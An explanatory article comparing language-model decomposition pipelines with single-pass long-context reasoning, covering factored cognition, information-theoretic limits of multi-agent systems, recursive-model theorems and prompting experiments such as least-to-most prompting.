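# Decomposed language-model pipelines versus end-to-end long-context reasoning

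## What is being compared, and where factored cognition comes in

A large language model is a program that produces text by continuing the text it has received. People can use one for a long or complicated task in two ways. In end-to-end reasoning, they give the model everything at once and let it work through the whole task. In a decomposition pipeline, they cut the task into parts, give each part to a separate run of the model, and merge the results. Engineers have built many variants of both. It isn't settled which works better, partly because the models keep changing and partly because a fair comparison is hard to set up.

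The question also bears on factored cognition, a hypothesis from AI safety research that is older than most of these systems. According to this hypothesis, complex reasoning breaks down into small, mostly independent steps, each of which a person or machine can do with limited context. Its proponents wrote it down when language models could take in only a page or two of text, whereas current models can take in several novels.

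### Tokens, calls and context windows

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Google's *Understand and count tokens* puts a token at about four characters, and 100 tokens at 60 to 80 English words. In a single model call, a program sends the model a prompt and the model generates an output. Nothing carries over to the next call unless the program sends it again. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning, called thinking tokens, before the final answer.

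The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can use in one call. Google's *Long context* compares it to short-term memory. It usually has to hold both the input and the output. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's documentation page for its flagship model, gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output.

### One document, two designs

Suppose a city has commissioned a 300-page report on a proposed rail line, and a councillor wants to know the largest risk to its budget. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so the report is roughly 120,000 tokens. The count depends on how the model splits words into tokens. AI Toolbox, a third-party guide, lists about 1.8 tokens per word for Anthropic's newer models, and at that rate the report could reach 170,000 tokens.

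In a single pass, the model receives the whole report and the question in one call. It can in principle relate any page to any other, but its accuracy tends to fall as the input grows, even when the input is well within the context window (researchers call this context rot).

In a pipeline, a program cuts the report into, say, ten chunks of thirty pages. Ten calls, the workers, each receive one chunk and the question, and each writes a note of perhaps 300 tokens on the budget risks in its pages. An eleventh call, the aggregator, writes the answer from the ten notes, which total about 3,000 tokens, a fortieth of the original.

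Whether that compression does harm depends on where the answer is. If page 212 states that steel prices are the largest risk, the worker with page 212 will very probably pass this on. But suppose the tunnelling budget on page 40 assumes dry ground, while a borehole survey on page 260 records water. Neither fact is alarming alone. The worker with page 40 has no particular reason to mention a routine assumption, the worker with page 260 can't compare the survey with the budget, and the aggregator may never receive both facts. Cross-chunk dependence is the degree to which an answer depends on relations between parts of the input that no single worker sees together. It is close to zero in the steel case and high in the tunnel case.

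A single pass is the simplest kind of end-to-end reasoning. A single-agent system, in which one model acts in one loop with one running history, is also end-to-end because it hands no part of the task to another call. It might search the rail report, open a few pages, take notes and search again, and may never have all 300 pages in its window. A multi-agent system consists of several model instances with separate contexts that pass messages to each other or to a coordinator. Often one instance, the orchestrator, plans the work and delegates it to subagents. Recursive language models are even harder to classify. The rail report is stored as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect it and can call itself on parts of it.

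### What a pipeline may split

"Decomposition" covers several different operations, and evidence about one of them need not carry over to the rest.

A pipeline can split the question into subquestions. For the councillor, these might be what the biggest items in the budget are, what each item assumes, and whether anything in the report contradicts those assumptions. Each subquestion can go to a call that receives the full report, so no call has to work from only some of the pages. The prompting experiments that began in 2022 mostly concern this kind of split, and they used problems so short that the size of the context window hardly mattered.

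The ten workers above split the input instead, so each has the same question but different pages. Studies of book summarization test this kind of split, as do long-input benchmarks that compare one pass with chunked reading. Cross-chunk dependence hurts performance under this split. Recursive readers tend to split the question and input together, since the model decides what to ask about each part.

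A pipeline can also split the output. A draft answer for the councillor might contain twelve factual claims, and twelve calls could each check one claim against the pages it is based on. The draft may well come from a single pass, so splitting the output is better seen as a check after end-to-end reading than as an alternative to it. Experiments that break summaries into separate claims are examples of this approach.

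Finally, a pipeline can divide the work among agents with tools. For example, one subagent searches the web for cost overruns on comparable lines, another recalculates the budget in a spreadsheet, and a third reads the report. The orchestrator can choose the subtasks as results come in, and the subagents act as well as read. The equal-compute comparisons of one agent with several, the accounts by companies that build multi-agent products, and the annotated records of failed runs all concern this kind of split. Evidence that agents interfere with each other's work when they write software together is weak evidence about whether ten workers can summarize ten chapters.

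### The factored cognition hypothesis

Factored cognition grew out of a training problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked how people could train a model on tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a transit system, where no single person can do the work or judge the result. Their method, iterated amplification, starts with a human expert *H* and a model *X*. To answer a question *Q*, *H* poses a fixed number of subquestions to *X*, one at a time, and then uses the answers to write an answer to *Q*. Christiano and colleagues call this team of one human and several copies of the model *Amplify*ᴴ(*X*). They then train *X* to predict the team's answers, which makes it a better assistant and so improves the team.

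One of their examples closely resembles the councillor's case. Someone asks what the largest risks are in implementing a hundred-page design document. *H* looks only at small parts of the document as needed, and they hope the subquestions will involve smaller and smaller parts until each depends on a few isolated facts.

Ought, a non-profit research organization, made the general idea its main project. Its project page, *Factored Cognition*, puts the hypothesis as a question: can we solve difficult problems by composing "small and mostly context-free contributions" from individuals who do not know the big picture? In the page's thought experiment, you have 15 minutes at a computer and can delegate up to 100 tasks to very fast copies of yourself, each of which also has 15 minutes of its own time. Every copy has 100 assistants too, which makes 10,000 at the second level, and the pattern continues.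 The question is what you still could not work out.

A talk published by Ought (2018) describes how such a tree would work. Every question gets a workspace, in which one person can answer it, make notes or pose sub-questions that go to other people. Only questions and answers pass between workspaces, and a short time limit keeps anyone from building up knowledge that the record does not contain. A book is too long to paste into a question, so the question contains a pointer to the book, which the recipient can open as needed. The recursive language models of 2025 and 2026 handle long inputs in much the same way.

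Factored cognition had two motives. First, a tree of bounded reasoners might solve problems that none of them could solve alone, so a system built by imitating people could eventually surpass them. Second, every step is small and explicit, so a human can check it, and a bad outcome would have to result from steps that people had endorsed. Ought considered this far from a guarantee, but a much better starting point than training on results alone.

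In their 2018 argument, Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of an interesting problem independently can be much less efficient than treating the problem as a whole. Their training scheme only needs a team of copies of the model to do better than a single copy by some margin, however inefficiently. If ten copies together do 10% better than one, that is enough. They also discard the decomposition after training, and the finished model answers directly by whatever method it has learned, which may well be holistic. So if one long-context model beats a pipeline on the same compute budget, the result counts against the stronger claim, which builders of pipelines make or imply, that a pipeline is the better way to run a trained model, but it does not refute the 2018 argument.

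The early evidence for decomposability was thin. Christiano and colleagues ran five toy tasks, such as finding the shortest path between two points in a graph of 64 vertices, with a hand-written algorithm (*H*) in place of the human. The model (*X*) learned these almost as quickly as it did from correct answers, with about twice the computation per question. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the decomposing algorithm per task, while ordinary supervised learning took tens of millions of labelled examples. That is a real saving in expert time, if it generalizes. But anybody could see how to split these problems, and the researchers acknowledge that the experiments shed no light on whether humans can decompose interesting real-world tasks. The setup was also roughly the reverse of a pipeline in which narrow workers report to an aggregator, because only *H* worked with a narrow view,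 while *X* encoded the entire context before it answered anything.

Ought argued that a tree of workspaces can run any algorithm, so if it fails on some problem, the reason is that people can't find the right program through short tasks. The hardest case seemed to be a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. A student who reaches it has solved dozens of easier problems and built up concepts along the way, and it was not clear how a crowd of people with 15 minutes each could replace that experience.

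### How context windows grew

In 2018 the technology limited models to narrow contexts. The model that Christiano and colleagues trained took inputs of at most 128 sentences of 8 tokens each, or 1,024 tokens. The table lists some later context lengths and the number of pages that would fit in each at 400 tokens a page.

| Date | Model | Context window (tokens) | Pages, roughly |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
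| 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 2,048 | 5 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (OpenAI) | 128,000 | 320 |
| 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 1,048,576 (input) | 2,600 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 200,000 | 500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | 1,000,000 | 2,500 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 1,050,000 (922,000 input) | 2,300 |

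With GPT-3, a developer would have had to split the rail report into about sixty calls just to read it. GPT-4 Turbo could barely fit it. Google's 2025 figure comes from *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, and those for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 come from Anthropic's model pages. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list the same million-token window for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Fable 5.1 that September, and the company's help page lists it for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. The page counts for the newest Claude models are too high because these models use more tokens per word. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on 13 October 2026, and AI Toolbox gives its window as 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input and output.

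So the largest windows at these three developers have barely grown since 2025. In 2026, million-token windows became common and, in some cases, cheaper to use. Anthropic announced in *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6* that a request of 900,000 tokens would cost the same per token as one of 9,000. OpenAI still doubles its input price for GPT-6 Astra once a prompt passes 272,000 tokens. The rail report is well below that threshold, and a pipeline is now optional for documents of its size.

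### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Using the same model on both sides is the obvious requirement. Three more are easier to miss: access to the input, compute, and tools.

If the single call receives only the first hundred pages because the rest do not fit, the experiment measures the effect of the window's size rather than the design. Current products can cause the same problem without the user noticing. According to Anthropic, Claude summarizes earlier messages when a conversation approaches the limit of its window (for paying users with code execution switched on), and its projects feature loads only the content relevant to the request. Someone who puts the rail report into such a project and asks the councillor's question may believe they are testing a single pass when they are testing a small pipeline. Window size can also vary by product, so the model's name alone is not enough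 to identify it. Claude Opus 4.6 has a window of 500,000 tokens in the chat product, a million in Anthropic's coding tool and 200,000 in Cowork, another Anthropic product.

Compute is harder to equalize, because there are several ways to count it. Ten workers that generate 5,000 thinking tokens each have used 50,000 before the aggregator begins. If they beat a single pass that stopped at 5,000, the extra thinking may explain the whole result. An equal-compute comparison therefore gives both systems the same amount of a declared resource, such as thinking tokens, and the choice of resource matters. Suppose a developer splits the councillor's question into ten subquestions and sends each with the full report. That takes 1.2 million input tokens, against 120,000 for a single pass. At GPT-6 Astra's list price of $10 per million, the input costs $12 against $1.20. If the developer caches the report,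 so that later calls reuse the processed text at a tenth of the price, the input costs about $2.60. The split therefore uses ten times as many input tokens as a single pass but costs only about twice as much with caching, and it might use no extra thinking tokens. Developers can have a practical reason to split a query this way. Google tells them that its models find a single fact in a long input with up to 99% accuracy but do worse when a query seeks several, so anyone who wants 100 facts at that accuracy would probably have to send 100 requests.

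Tools can affect performance more than either decomposition or long-context reasoning. GPT-6 Astra can use web search, file search, a code interpreter and a command-line shell, among other things. A single model with a shell could search the rail report for every mention of groundwater and read page 40 next to page 260, which the ten workers in the example cannot do. Conversely, subagents with web access could find out how far tunnels elsewhere ran over budget, which even a careful reading of the report would not reveal. When a multi-agent system with search outperforms a single call to the same model without tools, the search alone may account for the gap. Checking this requires a comparison with a single agent that has the same tools.

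## What theory predicts about splitting a task

Theorists have argued both for and against splitting a task, but their arguments conflict less than they seem to because they make different assumptions about the model. If a single model makes perfect use of everything in its context, handing parts of the task to other calls can only lose information. Splitting is more accurate beyond some input length if the model's accuracy falls fast enough as its input grows. Separate work examines what a system with small contexts could compute at all, leaving accuracy aside.

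### Why an ideal reader never gains from splitting

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) bases its case against splitting on the data processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory. Under this theorem, processing evidence before using it to predict something may make the prediction easier to compute, but it can't add information about the thing being predicted. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, explains that processing can't "create information out of thin air," though it can help a predictor in several other ways, such as by reducing noise.

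In Tran and Kiela's notation, Y is the correct answer, C is the full context available to a single model, and M is the set of messages that the agents in a multi-agent system pass on. The agents compute M from C, so M = g(C), where g is whatever procedure they follow, chance included. The entropy H(Y) measures how uncertain the answer is before anyone reads anything. For a yes-or-no question with even odds, it is one bit. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains after reading C, and the difference between the two is the mutual information I(Y;C), the amount that C reveals about Y. The agents had nothing but C to work from, so M can't reveal anything about Y that C does not. Therefore

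I(Y;C) ≥ I(Y;M).

The tunnel case from the rail report can be worked through with invented numbers. Beforehand, the odds that the tunnel will exceed its budget are even. Someone who reads page 40 next to page 260 knows the answer for certain, so I(Y;C) is one bit. The workers' notes omit the dry-ground assumption, and the aggregator reaches only 80% confidence. That leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so I(Y;M) is only 0.28 bits. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), a theoretical paper on when multi-agent systems help, cites a related theorem that gives the size of such a loss. If a forecaster's penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, relying on the messages raises its expected penalty by exactly the information that the evidence contains and the messages omit, which is 0.72 bits here.

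To get from bits to errors, Tran and Kiela define Pₑ(X) as the lowest error rate that any predictor could achieve if it saw only X. A reader with the full context C can imitate the best predictor that sees only the messages M by generating messages with the same procedure g and applying the same decision rule to them. It then gives the same answers with the same probabilities, so its error rate is the same. The full-context reader's best strategy can't be worse than this imitation, so Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M). In the tunnel example, the aggregator errs 20% of the time and the full reader never does.

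The imitation step alone would prove the result, without using bits. It assumes that a single reader can do all the workers' reading and the aggregator's merging inside one context without losing accuracy. Tran and Kiela present their argument as one about a fixed budget of thinking tokens, but no term in the derivation represents that budget. Pₑ is the error rate of the best conceivable predictor, however much computation it needs. The theorem therefore does not settle whether a real model does better alone on the same number of tokens, so they had to test that.

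### Where the argument stops applying

Tran and Kiela state that the result assumes perfect use of context, and they also model imperfect use. In their model, the single reader works from a degraded version of C in which noise, distractors or deletions have made some relevant material harder to recover. The data processing inequality still implies that C is at least as informative as either the degraded context or M, but it doesn't rank those two against each other, since neither is computed from the other. A worker that reads 12,000 tokens of the rail report may pick up a detail that the same model would miss among 120,000. If enough such details reach the aggregator, the pipeline can outperform the single reader, although it still can't beat an ideal reader of the whole report.

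*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* points out that this extension takes the level of degradation as given and doesn't link it to input length, so the theory can't predict the length at which a pipeline overtakes a single pass. When Tran and Kiela deliberately corrupted inputs, the pipeline they tested came out ahead only under heavy corruption of certain kinds.

Limited computation is a separate problem that would remain even if the model never overlooked a word. Suppose the rail report lists 4,000 budget items and the task is to add them up. A note with the correct total contains no information that the list lacks, but it is very useful to a model that can't reliably add 4,000 numbers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this idea precise by measuring information relative to the predictors an observer can run. Computation can create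 this kind of information, which violates the data processing inequality.

The same limits apply to the agent that receives the messages. *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough* (2026) treats this agent as a bounded decoder and proves that a message can contain everything an ideal reader would need and still not be the best message for that agent. For example, an aggregator may do worse with 400 correct figures from a worker than with their total. So a pipeline's wrong final answer doesn't show that the messages lost information, because the aggregator may have received what it needed and failed to use it.

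Tools lift a different restriction, because the inequality covers only closed systems, in which agents rework what they already have. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) applies it to successive rounds of discussion and concludes that if each round's outputs depend only on the previous round's, the information they hold about the original evidence cannot increase. An agent that goes back to the evidence can increase it by retrieving something the discussion had lost or never contained. Tran and Kiela leave tools out of their analysis. A single agent with the same tools can also go back to the evidence, so subagents gain an information advantage only if they look up more or look in better places.

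### Agents with the same evidence, and agents with different evidence

Some pipelines give every agent the same material, for instance the full rail report and a different subquestion. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves a limit on what communication can add in such cases, as part of *PACE*, a framework for comparing multi-agent systems with single agents at matched compute. All agents receive the context X_shared, and each also receives one private piece, X₁ to X_K. If the private pieces contain no information about the answer beyond what is in X_shared, then neither does the transcript of the agents' discussion, whatever the protocol or number of rounds. The proof again uses the data processing inequality, which applies because the transcript depends only on the evidence and on chance.

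This holds for an ideal reader with no outside feedback. A real model can improve by computing more on the same material, and discussion is one way to do this. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore stresses that the proposition doesn't rank debate against the simpler method of sampling several independent answers and taking a vote. Which method works better for the same number of tokens is an empirical question.

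When the evidence is split between agents, communication can add information, but sharing only part of the evidence may add none. In an example from PACE, three agents each hold one random bit, 0 or 1, and the answer Y is 1 if an odd number of the bits are 1 (the exclusive-or, or XOR, of the bits). With bits 1, 0 and 0, the answer is 1, and flipping any one bit changes it to 0. An agent that knows only its own bit has a 50% chance of guessing the answer. Two agents that pool their bits do no better, because the answer still depends on the missing bit. All three together can determine the answer with certainty. The three bits therefore jointly provide one bit of information about Y, although a second bit provides none to an agent that already has the first.

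A worker told to report only what looks relevant would send nothing here, since its bit is worthless by itself. If every worker has to report its bit regardless, the aggregator can solve the problem from three tiny messages. The tunnel case is less extreme because the dry-ground assumption and the borehole survey each shift the odds of an overrun a little, so a careful worker might mention either. But it has the same structure, and a pipeline's success may depend on asking workers for facts whose importance they can't judge. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi notes that split evidence is necessary for a gain in information but does not guarantee one, because agents must still disclose what they hold and interpret what they receive.

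Discussion can also lower accuracy. In a simple model from PACE, a fixed share of wrong agents switch to the right answer in each round of discussion, and a fixed share of right agents switch to a wrong one. If the shares are 20% and 10%, accuracy moves towards 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), about 67%, wherever it starts. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, and one that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The fixed shares are a strong simplification, since real agents presumably respond to how many of their peers disagree. Still, the model gives one reason discussion might help weak language models and hurt strong ones.

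An outside check, such as a test suite, changes the result. If the suite approves every correct change of answer and blocks more than half of the wrong ones, the group at 80% will improve. PACE also lists combining different models as a way to gain without splitting the evidence. Different models make the same errors less often than copies of one model do, so voting among them helps more.

### A ledger of losses for pipelines

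The case for splitting starts from the imperfect reader. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, study pipelines that cut a long input into chunks. They define a system's fidelity as the score of its answer divided by the score of an ideal answer, and they write it as a product:

system fidelity = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity.

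Task fidelity is the share of the ideal score that the system would reach if every worker wrote the best possible note in the required format and the best available aggregator merged them. Aggregator fidelity is the share of that score that remains when the real aggregator merges the same perfect notes. Model fidelity is the share that then remains when the real workers' notes replace the perfect ones. Hypothetical fidelities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 multiply to give 0.648 of the ideal score. Xu and colleagues define loss as the negative logarithm of fidelity, so losses add. In this example they are about 0.105, 0.105 and 0.223, for a total of about 0.43.

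The numerator of each ratio in this equation cancels the denominator of the next, so the equation holds for any pipeline and no experiment could refute it. It is useful because it separates the loss caused by splitting the task from the loss caused by the models' mistakes. But these losses are hard to measure separately. Nobody has the perfect notes for a real task, so Xu and colleagues had to rely on indirect measures in their experiments.

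Task fidelity depends on what the workers have to report as well as on the task. One of their examples is finding the second-smallest number in a long list. Suppose one worker has 3, 5 and 9 and another has 4, 8 and 10. If each returns its second-smallest number, the aggregator receives 5 and 8 but not the right answer, 4. If each returns its two smallest numbers instead, the aggregator receives 3, 5, 4 and 8 and can find the answer, even though the task and the chunks are the same. In the rail report, a worker that had to list every assumption behind a cost would include the assumption of dry ground, but its note would be longer.

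Xu and colleagues sort tasks into three regimes by which loss dominates. In the "trivial" regime, all losses are close to zero. Tasks that require finding one isolated fact, such as the steel-price question, typically belong here. In the "silo effect" regime, the split itself causes most of the loss, as in the tunnel case with short notes. A better model won't help much, because the missing connection never reaches the aggregator. In the "brain fog" regime, the input is so long that a single reader's accuracy collapses, and they expect chunking to help. The last label is slightly loose, because their formal definition of model loss concerns the errors of a pipeline's workers, but here they use the term for a single reader's confusion with the whole input.

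They also point out that a pipeline may be attractive for its speed and price, apart from its score. If all the workers run at once, the user waits for one short chunk and one merging step instead of a pass over the full input. Both designs read roughly the same number of input tokens, so a pipeline with cheaper workers can cost less as long as the workers' notes stay short.

### The length beyond which chunking wins

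The framework yields a prediction only once Xu and colleagues add assumptions about how loss grows. They assume that a single strong model's loss grows super-linearly with input length, meaning that the loss per token increases without limit. They also assume that a pipeline uses fixed-size chunks and that each chunk adds at most a fixed amount of loss, including overhead. The pipeline's loss then grows at most roughly in proportion to input length, so the single model's loss must eventually exceed it. Beyond some threshold length, the pipeline always has the lower loss, even if its workers are weaker models.

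An invented example shows how a new model can move the threshold. Let x be the input length divided by 50,000 tokens. Suppose the single pass has a loss of 0.1x² and the pipeline has a loss of 0.2 + 0.05x, where 0.2 is the fixed loss from splitting. The two losses are equal at x ≈ 1.69, or about 84,000 tokens. If a new model halves the single-pass coefficient to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the threshold moves to x ≈ 2.56, or about 128,000 tokens. The table converts the losses into fidelity.

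| Input length (tokens) | Single pass | Improved single pass | Pipeline |
| ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| 25,000 | 98% | 99% | 80% |
| 50,000 | 90% | 95% | 78% |
| 120,000 | 56% | 75% | 73% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 45% | 67% |

The rail report, at 120,000 tokens, falls between the two crossings, so the councillor would do better with the pipeline when using the older model and slightly better with a single pass when using the newer one. The newer model would probably also be a better worker and aggregator, which would move its crossing to a shorter length. The crossing depends on the combination of model, task and pipeline, so a result from one generation of models is a poor guide to where the crossing will be for the next.

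The assumption of super-linear loss can't hold at every length on at least some tests. On a four-option test, a model that has understood nothing can guess and be right a quarter of the time, which gives a fidelity of 25% and a loss of log 4, or about 1.39. A model can score lower, for example by failing to answer, but a fallback to random guessing would fix that, so the loss flattens out. In the invented example, the older model's single pass reaches the guessing level at about 186,000 tokens, and the 20% in the last row of the table is already worse than chance. The pipeline reaches that level at about 1.2 million tokens. From there on, both are guessing and they tie, whereas under the proposition the pipeline wins at every length past the threshold.

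The floor is lower for open-ended answers, but a model can still reach it. In a retrieval test by Xu and colleagues, their smallest model scored 1% at both 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, so its loss had stopped growing. Their general claim can still hold without the part about infinite length. A pipeline wins in practice if single-pass loss rises above the pipeline's at lengths people use, even if single-pass loss then stops growing. Whether this happens has to be measured, because it doesn't follow from the proof.

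The assumptions about the pipeline are also open to question. If every worker writes 300 tokens, the aggregator's input grows in proportion to the original, so an aggregator that is a language model should eventually suffer from context rot, just like the single reader. Xu and colleagues allow for this with a hierarchy of merges, but they assume that each merge has a bounded error. They also assume that the damage from splitting grows no faster than the input. That is not obvious on tasks where any two passages might be related, because ten chunks form 45 pairs and a hundred chunks form 4,950.

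### What small contexts can compute

Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, study whether, accuracy aside, a system whose calls all have small contexts could solve the problems that a large-context model can. They derive bounds on the number of agents and the amount of communication needed for each of three kinds of task: looking something up, tracking a changing state, and following a chain of linked facts. They find that communication provably helps under some conditions, while under others too few agents or too little bandwidth sets a hard limit.

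Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, prove a broader result about a model with two extra commands. The "call" command pauses the current context and opens a new one that contains only a subproblem. The "return" command closes that context and passes only the answer back to the one that opened it. The model can also make calls from within the new context, so paused contexts pile up in a stack. Local space is the length of the longest single context, and global space is the combined length of all of them. Only the active context has to fit into the model's window, because ordinary storage can hold the rest.

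Let n be the length of the input and S(n) a context length at least as large as n. By the theorem, a recursive model with local space proportional to S(n) can carry out any computation whose number of steps is at most exponential in S(n), or exp(O(S(n))). A model that writes all its reasoning into one growing context of length S(n) is limited to computations of roughly S(n)² steps at most, so it would need an exponentially long context to carry out the same computations.

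The saving is possible because numbering the steps of a computation takes much less space than recording them. Thirty binary digits are enough to label a billion steps. In a step-by-step computation, what a memory cell contains after step 1,000,000 depends on a few facts about the machine after step 999,999. Each of those facts is the answer to another short question, and so on back to the start. Every context therefore needs only the input, a label for the step, a label for the cell and a few returned answers, rather than the history of the computation. Ought had argued informally that a tree of short tasks can run any algorithm, and the theorem rigorously proves a related claim.

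Splitting a task into recursive calls takes more time and storage. Yang and colleagues note that the stack may have to be exponentially deep and that calls may repeat one another's work unless the system stores answers for reuse. If each question leads to three more and nothing is reused, a computation of 30 steps could take about 200 trillion calls.

A recursive system with a constant number of nested levels, such as an orchestrator with one layer of subagents, can solve exactly what a single agent can solve by periodically summarizing its own notes and deleting the originals. The theorem therefore gives a typical multi-agent product no advantage in principle over a single agent that manages its context well, although the product might still be faster or more accurate. Even deep recursion has a less certain advantage over summarizing than over a single growing context. For contexts of polynomial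 length, the advantage over summarizing depends on the complexity classes PSPACE and EXPTIME being different, which computer scientists widely believe but have not proved. Yang and colleagues also show that no recursive system with the same local space can solve more than the simple call-and-return model, so more elaborate controllers add no computational power.

### From possible to trained models

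Yang and colleagues' theorem is about long reasoning, whereas Xu and colleagues' result is about long inputs. The theorem doesn't imply that a recursive model would read the rail report better than a single pass would. It requires S(n) to be at least n, so every context in the construction has room for the entire input. Yang and colleagues state that recursion does not shorten the text a call must read. When the difficulty is finding a fact in a long document, recursion helps only if the model can retrieve the right passage.

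The theorem also establishes only that suitable weights exist. It assumes an idealized transformer, the usual architecture of language models, that executes every step correctly. A trained model has to find a decomposition and then follow it without mistakes. If each of 1,000 necessary calls is correct 99.9% of the time and nothing catches the errors, the whole computation succeeds about 37% of the time. Yang and colleagues reply that one long chain of reasoning has the same problem, and that discarding a subtask's scratch work at least keeps its errors out of the other contexts. That is a fair point, but if the subtask's answer is wrong, it is still passed back to the call that requested it.

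Yang and colleagues' experiments show that models can learn to recurse when people supply the recursive procedure. They fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter model to solve logic puzzles by trying a value for one variable, calling itself on the simplified puzzle and backtracking if that failed. It solved 98% of easy puzzles and 95% of medium ones. On hard puzzles, which it had not seen in training, it reached 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Much larger models did worse, but their scores came from an earlier study that had only prompted them, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of recursion from that of fine-tuning.

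A better-controlled test used the game of Go on a 4×4 board and compared three small models of identical design, trained on the same solver's search traces. The recursive model reproduced 38.5% of traces longer than any in training, compared with 5.6% for a model that summarized and 1.0% for one that used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. On ordinary test positions, the recursive model never needed more than 54 tokens of active context, while the step-by-step model needed up to 16,356. However, all three named the winner correctly on at least 96% of those positions. In both experiments, an existing algorithm provided the decomposition. Like the toy tasks of Christiano and colleagues in 2018, they therefore don't show that a model can find a good way to split a problem whose structure nobody has worked out.

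A follow-up by some of the same researchers suggests a benefit of splitting that the data-processing argument can't capture. Removing information from view never helps an ideal reader, but it may help a model that is still learning what to pay attention to. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that an ordinary model with the full history in view can imitate the recursive one while being only slightly larger. The usual guarantees then imply that it needs at most a constant factor more data on problems like those in training. But the full history also contains shortcuts. While the model evaluates a nested arithmetic expression, for example, an earlier intermediate value may still be visible and may happen to equal the final answer throughout the training data. Copying that value is simpler than doing the arithmetic, so a model biased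 toward simple rules will learn to copy. On slightly longer problems, the coincidence disappears and the model fails. A recursive model can't learn that particular shortcut, because the earlier value is not in its context.

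## Prompting experiments on short problems: questions into steps, summaries into claims

Many early experiments on decomposition used problems only a few lines long, so they mostly test whether a model reasons better when it is shown how to break a problem into steps. Most of them use few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains a handful of worked examples and the model continues the pattern. In chain-of-thought prompting, the examples include intermediate reasoning, so the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This happens in one call, so chain of thought represents end-to-end reasoning in these comparisons.

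A 2022 experiment by Ofir Press and others, cited in *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023), gave some reason to expect that explicit steps would help. It tested models on questions that combine several simpler ones. Even when models answered every subquestion correctly, they got about 40% of the combined questions wrong. Chain of thought narrowed this gap, and having the model ask and answer its own follow-up questions narrowed it further.

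### Least-to-most prompting

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) presents a method meant to help models solve problems harder than the examples in the prompt. The model first breaks the problem into easier subproblems, then solves them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next subproblem.

One test task is to join the last letters of a list of words, so "city, tunnel, water, budget" should give "ylrt". In the first stage, the prompt shows how to turn a list into a series of growing lists, and the model produces "city", then "city, tunnel", and so on up to the full list. In the second stage, the program sends a separate prompt for each of these lists. Each prompt contains two worked examples. One finds the letters of a two-word list from scratch, and the other adds a word to that list and reuses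 the previous answer. When the model reaches the full list, its prompt already contains the answer "ylr" for the first three words, so it only has to find the "t" of "budget" and append it.

The chain-of-thought prompt used the same two lists as examples but solved each from scratch. It scored 84.2% on four-word lists, against 94.0% for least-to-most prompting, and 31.8% against 74.0% on twelve-word lists. With eight examples instead of two, chain of thought still scored only 38.4% on the twelve-word lists, so the extra text in the least-to-most prompts doesn't explain the difference. Most of the errors in least-to-most prompting came from joining letters, such as leaving out the "w" that should have been added to "dte". If these errors are independent, 74% over twelve words corresponds to about 97.5% accuracy per word.

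The most striking result came from SCAN, a benchmark in which the model translates commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes JUMP LOOK LOOK LOOK. In the benchmark's length split, the test sequences are longer than any in the training set. Without further training, Zhou and colleagues prompted the GPT-3 model code-davinci-002 with eight examples of how to break a long command into shorter ones and fourteen examples of how to translate short commands. It solved 99.7% of the length split. Chain-of-thought prompting with the same fourteen translation examples but no decomposition stage solved 16.2%.

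| Task (code-davinci-002) | Chain of thought | Least-to-most |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| Last letters, 4 words | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| Last letters, 12 words | 31.8% | 74.0% |
| SCAN, length split | 16.2% | 99.7% |
| DROP, numerical questions about football | 59.6% | 73.4% |
| DROP, other numerical questions | 74.8% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, all problems | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| GSM8K, two-step problems | 76.7% | 74.5% |
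| GSM8K, five or more steps | 39.1% | 45.2% |

On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the overall difference was only 1.5 points. Least-to-most prompting did slightly worse on two-step problems and about six points better on those with at least five steps. In this version, a single call listed the subquestions and then answered them, so it was not a pipeline. Zhou and colleagues thought separate prompts might do better. On DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, the differences were larger, probably because most of its problems are trivial to decompose.

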